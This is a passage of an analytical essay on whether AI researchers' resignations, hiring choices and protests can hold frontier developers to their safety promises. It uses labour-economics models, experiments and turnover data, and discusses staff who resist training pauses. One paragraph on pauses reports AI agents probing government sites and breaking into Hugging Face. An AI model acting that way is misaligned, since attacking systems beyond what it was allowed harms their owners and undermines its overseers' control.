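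Candidates are well placed to apply this pressure. Someone with two offers has no unvested shares at either company, and turning one down is much easier than resigning. If a breach would put off twenty candidates as well as the thirty staff in the earlier example, and the harm to the developer is the same for each candidate as for each disaffected employee, then n rises from 30 to 50 and the bound from 12 to 20. A developer that hires continually also meets new candidates every year, so the loss could last longer.

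Candidates can find out whether a developer has published a policy or employs a team to study some danger, but not whether it rushed a test last month. Rivals therefore have most reason to copy the practices that people outside can see.

G also depends on how widely a practice has spread. A developer may want to drop a burdensome safeguard to keep up with rivals that do without it. If those rivals adopt the safeguard too, that reason disappears and G can fall. But G can also rise, because once every rival has accepted the same delay, the first to abandon it may pull well ahead.

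Amodei is reporting personal experience and has an interest in promoting his company. His essay doesn't specify X at this point, so readers can't check which rivals changed, or whether they did so because of lost recruits, a new law or a discovery that X was useful anyway. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, likes the practice but doubts that what candidates say about X is a reliable signal. Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so a candidate who wants the job has reason to praise X whether or not it matters to them. The rival then gets an exaggerated impression of how much recruits care about X.

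Mowshowitz admits that a false signal of this kind usually does good. But it is a weak basis for enforcement, because a rival that copies a practice to please job candidates may drop it on finding that few of them would have gone elsewhere. Mowshowitz worries more that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards more powerful AI. Amodei accepts part of this, saying that the leading company does the most to raise others' standards but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

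### A mission as a promise to staff

A developer that recruits on its mission makes promises both to the public and to employees who turned down other jobs because of them. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court for permission to file an amicus brief, a document in which people who are not parties to a case offer the judge information or arguments. They wanted to explain what OpenAI had told them. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company over its departure from its original nonprofit mission, and the twelve feared that OpenAI's planned restructuring would end its nonprofit's control of the business.

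According to The Decoder, the signatories had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, and some had led research or policy work. They wrote that nonprofit control had been a critical condition of their involvement and had drawn in people who cared about safety. According to the brief, which is reproduced in All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition*, staff cited this structure to candidates as a reason to join. The signatories also described a company-wide meeting in late 2020, covered too in Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025), where the chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed how much the nonprofit's oversight mattered to the company's mission. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI that year, so Altman may have had particular reason to reassure everyone else.

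The former employees also pointed to OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles that contains one of the most demanding safety promises any developer has made. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A company answerable only to its investors would find that promise very hard to keep. By the former employees' account, OpenAI's recruiters used the nonprofit much as Besley and Ghatak would expect, as a safeguard against mission drift.

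The twelve argued that removing the nonprofit's control would therefore breach the trust of employees who had joined because of these commitments, according to MLex's summary of the brief in *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). One of them, Todor Markov, called the mission a facade, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI answered that the nonprofit was staying and that its mission would not change.

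Even if Markov is right, a company that recruits on a mission it doesn't believe in still hires people who do, and they raise n. They may also raise q, because employees remember what a recruiter or chief executive said a promise meant, and so may recognise a breach that a lawyer could explain away to outsiders, who have only the published wording.

The twelve had all left OpenAI before they wrote the brief, so they could no longer put pressure on it by quitting. They could still embarrass it and discourage recruits. The judge refused to accept the brief, saying it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then at issue. A promise made in a job interview may matter a great deal to the person who hears it and still not be legally enforceable.

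Anthropic tries to select people who care about its mission, as well as advertising the mission to them. Axios' *Anthropic job candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that candidates go through a culture interview that includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. According to Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026), the question is what they would do if the stock fell to zero. If the interview works, Anthropic is hiring the people who would object most if it broke its promises, which makes those promises more credible. But candidates can guess the right answer. Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, which suggests that some who aren't still pass the interview.

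### Why activism has worked before

Hassabis spoke of individuals showing their disapproval by leaving. Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, studied why researchers had also won changes by acting together. His paper *Activism by the AI Community* covers 2013 to 2019 and attributes their successes to a coherent shared culture and to strong bargaining power, which came from high demand for scarce talent.

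The culture matters because it lets people who have never met respond to the same event in the same way. AI researchers went to the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and held similar ideas about professional responsibility. In April 2018, for example, fifty of them announced that they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. They could boycott the university without resigning from anything, and it stood to lose its foreign collaborators all at once. KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on such weapons.

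Belfield uses a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Belfield thought AI researchers had plenty of it because their employers could not easily replace them or keep operating with only a few staff. A company also can't stockpile software before a dispute the way a mine can stockpile coal, because software needs constant maintenance. Companies that sell to the public also have to worry about their reputation, which made Google easier to influence than Palantir, a contractor that relies on a few large clients. All of these factors raise L. By the same reasoning, L should be lower at an AI developer that earns its money from businesses than at one that depends on public goodwill.

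Researchers also seemed willing to act on their views. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few researchers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say, even after leaving.

The best-known success on Belfield's list is Google's decision in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. In an appendix, Belfield explains such episodes with the idea of a veto player, someone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Managers and the government seem to have thought they could decide about military AI between themselves, and then found that the staff had a say as well.

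Researchers are better placed to prevent some breaches than others. A developer that has promised never to build a certain kind of system needs engineers to break that promise, and they can refuse. But if it has promised computing power to a safety team, it can simply not provide it, which leaves no task for anyone to refuse. The successes Belfield describes mostly resemble the first case. They concerned weapons and military contracts, where the objectionable work was easy to identify and many researchers already opposed it. Staff have a much less obvious occasion to protest when a developer rewrites the threshold for a safety test.

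Belfield acknowledged that the conditions might not last. Estimates of the talent pool already ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, and universities were training more. Newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might share less of the old culture. More replacements would reduce L and T, and a looser community would reduce n. Belfield replied that demand might grow as fast as supply, and that support for organisers could help keep the community together.

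### Labour as the last constraint

A more urgent version of the argument appeared in early 2026, soon after hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter backing limits that Anthropic had set on military uses of its models. The argument was that every other check on developers had failed. Customers had rewarded the companies that moved fastest and resented models that lectured them. Europe had postponed its deadlines, and the American government had withdrawn its earlier order on AI. Developers were loosening their own commitments, and once they went public they would have to answer to investors who wanted growth. The remaining check was the people who build the models, who could refuse to build them unless their conditions were met.

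In the enforcement condition, this means that fines and lost customers add almost nothing to the developer's expected loss, so staff reactions alone must outweigh G. "Last" is an exaggeration, since California's SB 53 was already in force. But its fines are small compared with the revenue from a major release, and it does not cover every promise. Staff may be the main obstacle to a breach of many of the most demanding promises.

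According to the same argument, this obstacle is temporary, and researchers had about a year to turn their influence into something more durable, such as safety requirements in customers' contracts. One reason for the deadline was the expected stock market listing, and Anthropic did list on schedule, in November 2026. The other reason was automation, because if AI can do part of a safety researcher's job, a threat to leave puts less of the work at risk. Suppose AI could make up for 40% of what the developer loses when a researcher becomes disaffected. L would fall from 0.2 to 0.12, and the bound in the earlier example would fall from 12 to 7.2, even if every researcher felt as strongly as before.

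Some readers objected that safety researchers never had any leverage to lose. Perhaps developers pay for safety work mainly to please their best capability researchers, many of whom care about it. In that case, n should count those capability researchers, and automating safety research would change little. The capability researchers would keep their influence until AI could do their jobs, and one of these readers remarked that by then it would be too late for staff pressure to matter.

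### How to tell whether the view is right

Counting resignations can't settle whether the threat of them keeps developers honest. If a developer keeps a promise because it fears resignations, nobody resigns over it, but nobody would resign either if the promise were easy to keep or if the staff did not care about it. However, if many researchers resign and the developer breaks the promise anyway, that is evidence against the view, at least for that promise.

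We should learn more by comparing promises. If staff enforce them, developers should be more likely to keep promises that many employees can check than promises that only a few executives can check. Developers should also give way sooner when they can't replace the employees who object. A company that recruited its staff with a safety mission should break fewer promises than a rival that faces the same commercial pressure but recruited with pay alone.

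Amodei's claim is easier to test because it concerns the order of events. If it is right, rivals should adopt a practice soon after losing job candidates over it, before a law or a large customer demands it. They should also still follow the practice a few years later, when it has become expensive.

The best evidence would be internal emails or minutes in which a developer's executives consider breaking a promise, discuss how their researchers would react, and decide to keep it. Companies rarely publish such records, but lawsuits sometimes make them public.

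## The views that staff pressure is too weak, or pushes the wrong way

Staff can hold a developer to its safety promises only if their objections hurt it and the objectors outweigh any colleagues who would rather see the promises broken. Some critics doubt the first condition and think a developer can lose its most principled researchers and carry on much as before. Others doubt the second and think researchers do have power but will mostly use it to punish a developer that slows down.

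### How a developer can absorb departures

The researchers who cared most about a safety promise are the most likely to resign when the developer breaks it. The people who apply for their jobs may already know about the breach and not mind it much. The developer soon has as many researchers as before but fewer critics, so its next breach meets less resistance.

This argument depends on who leaves. In the earlier example of four researchers who accepted lower pay for the sake of a promise, the least committed left first when the developer weakened it. But a serious breach may make the job itself feel wrong. Staying is hard for researchers who decide that their employer has become dangerous, and it is hardest for those who care most, so the most committed may leave first.

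Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a drain of this kind to Fortune (2024). About 30 people had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can), and by August only about 16 remained. His impression was that people were "sort of individually giving up", without coordinating. If the number of potential objectors falls from 30 to 16, the bound in the enforcement condition falls from 12 to 6.4. The chance that anyone notices a breach probably falls too, since the people who left knew a lot about what the promises meant. If that chance drops from 50% to 30%, the bound falls further, to about 3.8. A breach worth 5 would then be profitable, though it wouldn't have been before the departures.

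Replacing people is rarely this smooth. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that stay together, so frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. Each resignation therefore harms the developer more, at least until the newcomers have learned the work. But this strengthens staff pressure only if the developer needs the interrupted projects.

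### What economists can prove about exit

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, worked out how far other people's reactions cancel out a boycott. Their example is pollution. Each firm can stay dirty and cause harm h, or pay a cost δ to become clean. Some consumers refuse to buy from dirty firms, which makes dirty goods cheaper, and the lower price tempts people who don't care about pollution to buy more of them. If a share s of consumers joins the boycott and there are N firms, the number that become clean is

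C = sN − s(1 − s)δ/τ

The second term is the part of the boycott that the other consumers undo. It is small when τ is large, that is, when a lower price does little to increase what people buy.

Suppose there are 100 firms and 10% of consumers join the boycott. If δ/τ is 10, about nine firms become clean. If it is 50, between five and six do, and if it is 120, none do. A boycott by 10% of consumers never makes more than 10% of firms clean. Broccardo and colleagues find the same pattern for investors who sell their shares in dirty firms, because other investors buy those shares at a discount.

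People also have to be willing to take part. In the model, each person gives the welfare of others a weight between 0 (entirely selfish) and 1. Nobody boycotts or sells if, even for the most public-spirited person, this weight multiplied by the harm a firm does is less than three-quarters of the cost of preventing that harm. The paper's example is the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million on incinerating a toxic substance that went on to do an estimated $350 million of damage. If every firm faced that choice, and no investor gave other people's welfare more than about 4% of the weight they gave their own, none would sell.

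Voice works much better in the model, because shareholders can vote. Someone with $500,000 spread across the American stock market would have lost about 19 cents if DuPont had cleaned up. They would have voted for the cleanup if they valued its $331 million social gain at more than 19 cents, so a majority of shareholders who cared even very slightly about the public would have been enough. But the Bronfman family, which owned about a fifth of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million, so it would have had to care much more about the public to vote the same way.

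The voting result doesn't apply to workers. Researchers have no binding vote on whether their employer keeps a safety promise, and Broccardo and colleagues explicitly leave out other forms of voice, such as complaints from staff. Even researchers with voting shares would resemble the Bronfmans more than the diversified saver, since many have much of their wealth in one company. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020), an earlier summary of the same research, makes this point about managers with stock options, who are too reluctant to reduce pollution because they bear too much of the cost.

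The boycott result applies better to workers, though Broccardo and colleagues argue this without a formal model. When workers who care refuse to join dirty firms, those firms raise pay and workers who don't care take the jobs, as the replacement argument predicts. How easily firms can replace the workers who refuse depends on how many more people higher pay attracts. If few people have the skills, dirty firms struggle to fill their posts, and a boycott by workers can succeed where one by consumers would fail. AI developers seem to be in this position for now, at least when hiring people who can train a frontier model.

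The result also changes if one employer dominates the market. Suppose a developer is the only possible employer of 100 researchers, each of whom earns it 0.36 per period, and keeping a promise would cost it 10 per period. If 27 of them refuse to work for a developer that breaks the promise, breaking it loses the developer 9.72, which is less than the cost of keeping it, so the developer breaks it. If 28 refuse, the loss would be 10.08, so the developer keeps the promise and all 28 go on working there, having given up nothing. Frontier AI has several employers competing for the same people, so it falls between this case and the competitive market. Having so few developers also makes the smooth formula misleading. Broccardo and colleagues note that when firms can't be partly clean, one more person leaving may achieve nothing or may make a whole firm turn clean.

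Two other differences make researchers more likely than consumers to act. The 2020 summary concludes that with realistic levels of altruism nobody would exit unless the pollution was extremely harmful, and some AI researchers think the harm they are dealing with is that severe. Consumers also have a commitment problem, because they can announce a boycott and then, once firms clean up, go back to buying the cheaper dirty goods. A researcher who has publicly resigned has already carried out the threat, though one who has only talked about resigning is as hard to believe as the consumer.

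Broccardo and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their analysis is that it takes people's values as fixed. But exit can change minds, since the press can report each well-known person who joins a campaign. Something similar happened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, two Anthropic safety team leads then publicly supported parts of what Coxon had said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Coxon's exit therefore led to more open criticism from inside the company, at least for a while, but this does not show whether it changed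 what Anthropic did.

### Whether safety researchers have any leverage

Sceptics who think safety researchers never had any leverage can point out that losing its safety team may let a developer release its next model sooner, whereas losing its capability researchers may leave it unable to train that model. Being scarce doesn't give safety researchers leverage if investors place no value on their results and the developer funds them mainly to please its capability researchers.

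In Besley and Ghatak's model, such a policy could easily pay for itself. Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the developer, and a respected safety team raises the mission motivation of each of the developer's 100 capability researchers from 0.20 to 0.25. Profit per researcher rises from 0.25 to about 0.276, which increases total profit by nearly 2.6 per period. The developer therefore gains from any safety team that costs less than this, even if nobody ever uses the team's results.

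But the team's reputation among its colleagues is what earns the developer this money, so the developer can deny the team computing power or ignore its advice as long as the capability researchers don't notice or don't mind. When a safety researcher threatens to resign, managers need only consider how many capability researchers would be upset.

This probably goes too far. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't cause damage, so some safety work also makes models easier to sell. Under laws such as SB 53, a large developer also needs people to carry out the tests that its published framework describes. Still, these are reasons to keep only the safety work that customers or regulators ask for, and the most demanding promises often go beyond that.

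The more hopeful reply is that capability researchers may care about safety themselves. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on an open letter published that July, all from people at companies building frontier models, and the total later passed 1,300. If even a tenth of the signatories would become disaffected after a breach at their own company, and they were spread evenly over four developers, n would be about 30 at each, as in the earlier example. This doesn't count anyone who hadn't signed.

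Signing that letter did little to threaten Anthropic, however. It asked for tools that could slow the automated development of AI, and Dario Amodei signed it too, so Anthropic's employees were agreeing with their boss. Someone can also be very worried about AI and still want their own employer to move fast. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic team leader who responded, said that senior employees were the most concerned, and that fear of less responsible competitors was one reason companies keep building. A researcher who shares that fear may think a promise to pause has become dangerous, because keeping it would let a less responsible company take the lead.

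### A workforce that enforces speed

If enough researchers think this way, or simply enjoy building powerful models, staff pressure will work against the promise. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post written after the November 2023 revolt at OpenAI, argues this about conditional pauses, in which a developer stops training more powerful models once its models reach some level of danger. Such a pause would disrupt many people's work at once. Senior staff would have to change roles, and some people would have little to do and might fear for their jobs.

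A pause would most affect the people building the frontier models, and upsetting them would hurt the developer most. They tend to have high status and long tenure, so they can rally their colleagues. They also have skills and inside knowledge that would help any rival still training models. A developer that expects to lose them has a strong reason never to pause, and one that pauses anyway loses people to competitors that don't. A commenter added that many employees receive part of their pay as a stake in future profits, which would be worth far less if the developer stopped improving its models.

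The post also describes how researchers leaving a paused developer could increase the danger to everyone else. A pause is supposed to limit how many developers reach a dangerous stage of development, because each one that does may fail to stop in time. If the paused developer's researchers help its rivals catch up, more companies will reach that stage. It would be safer for those researchers to stay where they are, even if they did nothing.

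Top researchers seem to dislike working for a company that has fallen behind. In June 2026, Google DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, when its best models often ranked outside the top five on leaderboards. The Fortune (2026) reporter, who had interviewed Jumper several times, doubted that money was the reason and thought he must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. Woo, in *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction*, quotes the question, "Why would you go to a less advanced lab just for money?" Axios reports that top researchers care deeply about access to computing power and influence over what gets built.

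None of this proves that researchers would leave during a pause. DeepMind hadn't stopped for safety, and Jumper chose a company known for both its models and its safety mission. A developer that pauses while it has the world's best model may keep its prestige for some time. But the evidence suggests that researchers' loyalty depends partly on being near the frontier, and a long pause puts that position at risk.

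A pause could also draw new people into the race. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, published in August 2026, records how a supporter of pausing became more wary of it after a conversation with a researcher at Anima Labs. One commenter on the piece argued that many capable people don't try to build frontier models because they assume they could never catch up with the leaders, and that if the leaders stopped, "armies will join the race". Another replied that these people could put their skills to many other good uses, including finding clever applications for existing models. The newcomers would also need a lot of money and computing power. Even so, a researcher who wanted to leave a paused developer might find more places to go than there are today.

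The researcher from Anima Labs also predicted that politics would make a pause almost impossible to end. If a developer's staff believed that, even a generous offer to wait would not hold them for long.

### How a developer could keep its staff through a pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests remedies that mostly aim to make a pause less of a shock. The developer could run an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on whether a pause will happen, and warn everyone if one looked likely within a year. It could keep an up-to-date plan for moving people to other projects, and offer unhappy staff paid leave, perhaps for several years. It could also build a culture in which people admire small personal sacrifices for safety. Developers could agree to pause together, which would leave researchers with fewer rivals to join.

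Some commenters suggested that developers pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value if capability work stopped, and buy back shares that employees already held. This would remove a financial reason to oppose a pause, but it would require a lot of cash. A developer could also tell recruits that it expects to pause one day and that their shares may then lose value. By Rosen's reasoning, the people who would mind most would then tend to work elsewhere, leaving a workforce that found a pause easier to accept.

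Another suggestion was to give every employee a "pause role", a safety project they would join if training stopped. Commenters disagreed about how hard this would be. One thought large companies rarely change what most of their people do within days or weeks, and that nobody could plan the details without knowing what had caused the pause. Another replied that software companies reorganise all the time, and that only a fairly small number of researchers would need new work, since the people who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before. This commenter added that the good researchers probably had ideas for safety projects already.

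The post assumed that developers had almost no plans for a pause, though its writer admitted to knowing almost nothing about their internal workings. A commenter writing as an Anthropic employee replied that the company had discussed what it would do, and expected a pause to be stressful mainly because of whatever had made it necessary.

Another objection was that a developer that pays people to wait spends its reserves while its lead disappears, and can't keep talent scarce for long. One commenter estimated that fewer than a few thousand people had ever had access to the necessary computing power, and expected tens of thousands more to learn the work if there were demand for them. Paid leave might therefore delay rivals for a year or two, but not indefinitely. Moving researchers to safety work avoids part of this problem, because the developer gets something useful for its money and may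 be able to end the pause sooner.

OpenAI tried something like this during its August 2026 pause, when it shifted resources towards safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). But Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a new and significantly more powerful model on August 28. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* then described the company's second pause in three months. So a developer can briefly stop some of its training and find other work for its staff, which is much easier than asking them to wait for a year or more.

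Researchers' patience with a pause may also depend on the reason for it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman described the break-in at Hugging Face as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Researchers who have just watched their own agents attack another company need little persuading that something is wrong. Researchers may be less patient if the developer pauses because of an ambiguous test result, and Anthropic has said that many of its tests give ambiguous results.

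### When some staff punish a kept promise

The enforcement condition in its original form counts only the staff who react to a breach. Now suppose that m people would react badly if the developer kept its promise, that each of them would cost it K per period, and that the loss would last for P periods. By breaking the promise, the developer gets G and also avoids this loss. Staff reactions therefore deter a breach only if

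G + m · K · P < q · n · L · T

The left-hand side has no term for the chance of discovery, because everyone who trains models for a living would notice that training had stopped. This gives people who oppose a pause an advantage over those who would object to a breach, because managers may be able to hide a breach.

The disaffection of the thirty researchers from before gives an expected loss of 12. Suppose that some capability researchers would leave during a pause, and that their posts would stay empty for two periods after training resumed. Each of them earns the developer 0.6 per period when it is training models, compared with 0.36 for an average post. G already includes the work that the pause itself prevents. The table shows how the bound changes.

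| What staff do | Expected loss from a breach | Loss from keeping the promise | Staff deter a breach worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves over the pause | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Five leave over the pause | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten leave over the pause | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ten want to leave, but eight stay for extra pay of 0.2 each | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Ten leave over the pause, and staff are certain to notice a breach | 24 | 12 | 12 |

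Ten capability researchers can thus cancel out the pressure from thirty of their colleagues. If each departure also helped a rival, and so lost the developer another 0.2 per period, the loss from keeping the promise would rise to 16. The developer would then break the promise even if it lost nothing else by pausing. The remedies can restore much of the deterrent, provided that their burden is small compared with the value of the people they retain.

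Under the replacement argument, staff pressure weakens further. Suppose twenty of the thirty objectors have already left over an earlier breach, and the developer has replaced them with twenty people who joined because it moves fast. The expected loss from another breach is now only 4. If five of the newcomers would leave over a pause, and each is worth an average of 0.36 per period for two periods, the loss from keeping the promise is 3.6. Subtracting this from 4 gives a bound of 0.4, down from 12.

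Some of these numbers would improve if all the leading developers paused together, since a researcher who hated waiting would have fewer places to go. This may be one reason developers now ask for outside help. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

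The balance also depends on the promise. A promise to test a model before release may delay the launch, but most capability researchers can start on the next model in the meantime, so m should be small. A promise to give a fifth of the company's computing power to safety research takes away computing power they want, and more of them may resent it. A promise to stop training takes away their main work, so staff are most likely to help a developer break that promise.

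## Whether researchers give up pay for safety, and how many do

The number of researchers at a developer who would react to a broken safety promise could be anywhere from three to three hundred. One way to estimate it is to look at pay, since researchers who accept less to work for a developer with a safety mission must value that mission. Economists have measured such sacrifices in other jobs, but they are much harder to detect at AI developers, partly because Anthropic, which recruits on its safety mission, also reportedly pays more than its rivals.

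### Evidence from other jobs

Many scientists like to choose their own research questions and publish the answers, but only some companies let them. Those companies may also hire better scientists, so *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that each biologist had received. Employers that allowed this freedom tended to offer the same biologist lower pay.

If a company banned publishing after its scientists had accepted lower pay for the right to publish, they would know as soon as it blocked a paper. They would also be worse off personally, since publications help people get their next job. A safety promise, by contrast, mainly protects other people, and researchers may not notice a breach. Stern's result shows that researchers will give up pay for work they enjoy, but not that they would give up as much for the public's benefit.

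Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested something closer to a public promise. Burbano hired freelancers through two websites without telling them about the experiment, and gave a random subset information about the employer's social responsibility. On Elance, where a typical job was worth hundreds of dollars, the freelancers who got this information bid 44% less for the same work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where tasks take minutes and rarely pay more than a dollar, the average effect was marginal, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would normally have demanded.

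If AI researchers behave the same way, the people whose departure would hurt a developer most are also the ones who care most about its promises. That would raise L, the loss per person in the enforcement condition. However, a freelancer who bids low for one short job risks far less than a researcher who accepts lower pay for years.

Burbano's surveys also suggest that the Mechanical Turk workers responded because they took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. A breach could therefore worry researchers who have no particular interest in safety, because a company that breaks its word to the public might break its word to them too. This would raise n, the number who react. But the developer could probably win these researchers back by treating them well, without restoring the promise.

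A good cause can also make people work less. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, employed more than 3,000 people and found that 20% more of them shirked their main task when the employer introduced social responsibility. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. Researchers might similarly feel that they have done enough by joining a careful company, and not object when it breaks a promise. Dropping the mission would then reduce effort less than Besley and Ghatak's model predicts.

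### What happens when workers oppose the mission

Few people oppose the aims of a typical charity, so most experiments compare workers who like a mission with workers who don't care about it. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, used the 2012 American presidential election to study people working for a cause they disliked. They asked students about their politics and, about two weeks later, began bringing them in to address and stuff campaign letters for fifteen minutes. They randomly assigned each of the 207 participants to work for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Everyone got $20, and some also got 50 cents or a dollar for each letter.

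Students working for their own side finished 72% more letters than students working for the other side. The table shows the average for each group.

| | $20 only | $20 plus a payment per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Working for their own side | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| Working for the other side | 6.3 | 11.8 |

Suppose a breach makes a committed researcher feel that she has gone from working for her own side to working for the other. If she reacted like these students, her output on flat pay would fall by more than half, and bonuses would recover about two-thirds of the loss. A researcher who decides that her employer is making a catastrophe more likely may even dislike helping it succeed. Besley and Ghatak's model doesn't allow for this, because mission motivation in it can't fall below zero. About four in ten of the students who worked for the other side on flat pay took the $20 and finished no letters.

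Carpenter and Gong also measured how much the students cared. In the first survey, they let each student split $100 with a campaign, and promised to carry out the choices of five students picked at random. More than 90% of the students preferred one of the candidates. Yet only about half of those who later stuffed letters had given a campaign any money, even though the $100 was a windfall they would probably never receive.

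Carpenter and Gong's averages imply that even the students who gave nothing finished more letters for their own candidate (about 15) than for the other (about 11). Some people who won't pay for a cause will still work less hard against it. Counting the researchers who give up pay for safety would therefore miss some who would react to a breach.

The size of the disagreement also mattered. The students placed themselves and both candidates on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Students one point away from their candidate produced about as many letters as those who shared their candidate's exact position, while a gap of four points reduced output by nearly seven letters. A developer that weakens a promise slightly may therefore lose almost nothing.

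Workers also seem to care about their employer's sincerity. In another experiment, *What drives motivated agents* compared the effect of working for the right cause with that of having an employer who chose that cause. The employer's choice mattered more. So a developer that keeps its promise only because a regulator insists may get little extra effort from its staff, and one that openly resents the promise may lose some of their goodwill even without breaking it.

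None of these experiments took a mission away from people who had already accepted lower pay for it. Such people might react more strongly than a student who was assigned the wrong candidate, because they feel cheated, or less strongly, because they have friends at work and projects they want to finish.

### What staff turnover shows

The most quoted evidence about AI researchers comes from the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. The report found that 80% of employees who joined Anthropic stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

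Anthropic's retention rate was only two points higher than DeepMind's, and its lead over OpenAI could have many causes, so these figures don't establish that its safety mission attracts engineers and keeps them. SignalFire's explanation doesn't mention safety. It credits Anthropic's culture, including researchers' autonomy, flexible working and the freedom to advance without becoming a manager. It adds that engineers like to work on products they use, and that many use Anthropic's model, Claude.

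The figures also have weaknesses. SignalFire took them from LinkedIn profiles, which are self-reported and may be out of date. It couldn't separate Meta's AI researchers from its other employees, so the 64% covers the whole company. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to assess because of their small headcounts and short histories. As that headline suggests, SignalFire's next figures, published only three months later, were much more favorable to Meta.

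Company size can also distort the ratios of moves between employers. If, for example, 55 of 2,000 DeepMind engineers moved to Anthropic and five of 400 Anthropic engineers moved to DeepMind, the ratio would be 11 to 1, but each DeepMind engineer would be only 2.2 times as likely to move as each Anthropic engineer. SignalFire published the ratios without the underlying numbers of people, and acknowledged that some movement from DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team to a fashionable start-up was to be expected.

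Employers also make it harder to leave. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that DeepMind has used contracts that stop some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months while still paying them. This may partly explain why DeepMind's retention rate is so close to Anthropic's. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra equity of $20 million or more, to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence, a company started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. These offers suggest that losing certain researchers would be very expensive for OpenAI, but not that those researchers wanted to leave for safety reasons.

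*State of Talent Report* (SignalFire, 2026) did not update the comparison, but it reported that engineers at large technology companies had an attrition rate of about 9%. If that is a yearly rate, about 83% of them would still be there after two years, slightly more than Anthropic's 80%. This comparison is rough, because large companies have many long-serving engineers, who are less likely to leave than new recruits. But it suggests that a company can keep its engineers without a safety mission.

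Another data company, Zeki, has newer figures on how many researchers and advanced engineers join a company for each one who leaves. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026), the ratio in 2025 was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

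These ratios reflect growth more than loyalty. If two companies with 1,000 researchers each lose 50 a year, but one hires 1,100 people and the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 and 2, although their researchers are equally likely to leave. The decline in DeepMind's ratio could mean that more people are leaving, that it is hiring fewer, or both.

### Who refused Meta's money

Meta's recruiting for a new superintelligence team in the summer of 2025 tested more directly how much researchers valued their jobs. Besides the $100 million signing bonuses, Meta reportedly offered one Apple researcher more than $200 million (Shibu, 2025, *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*).

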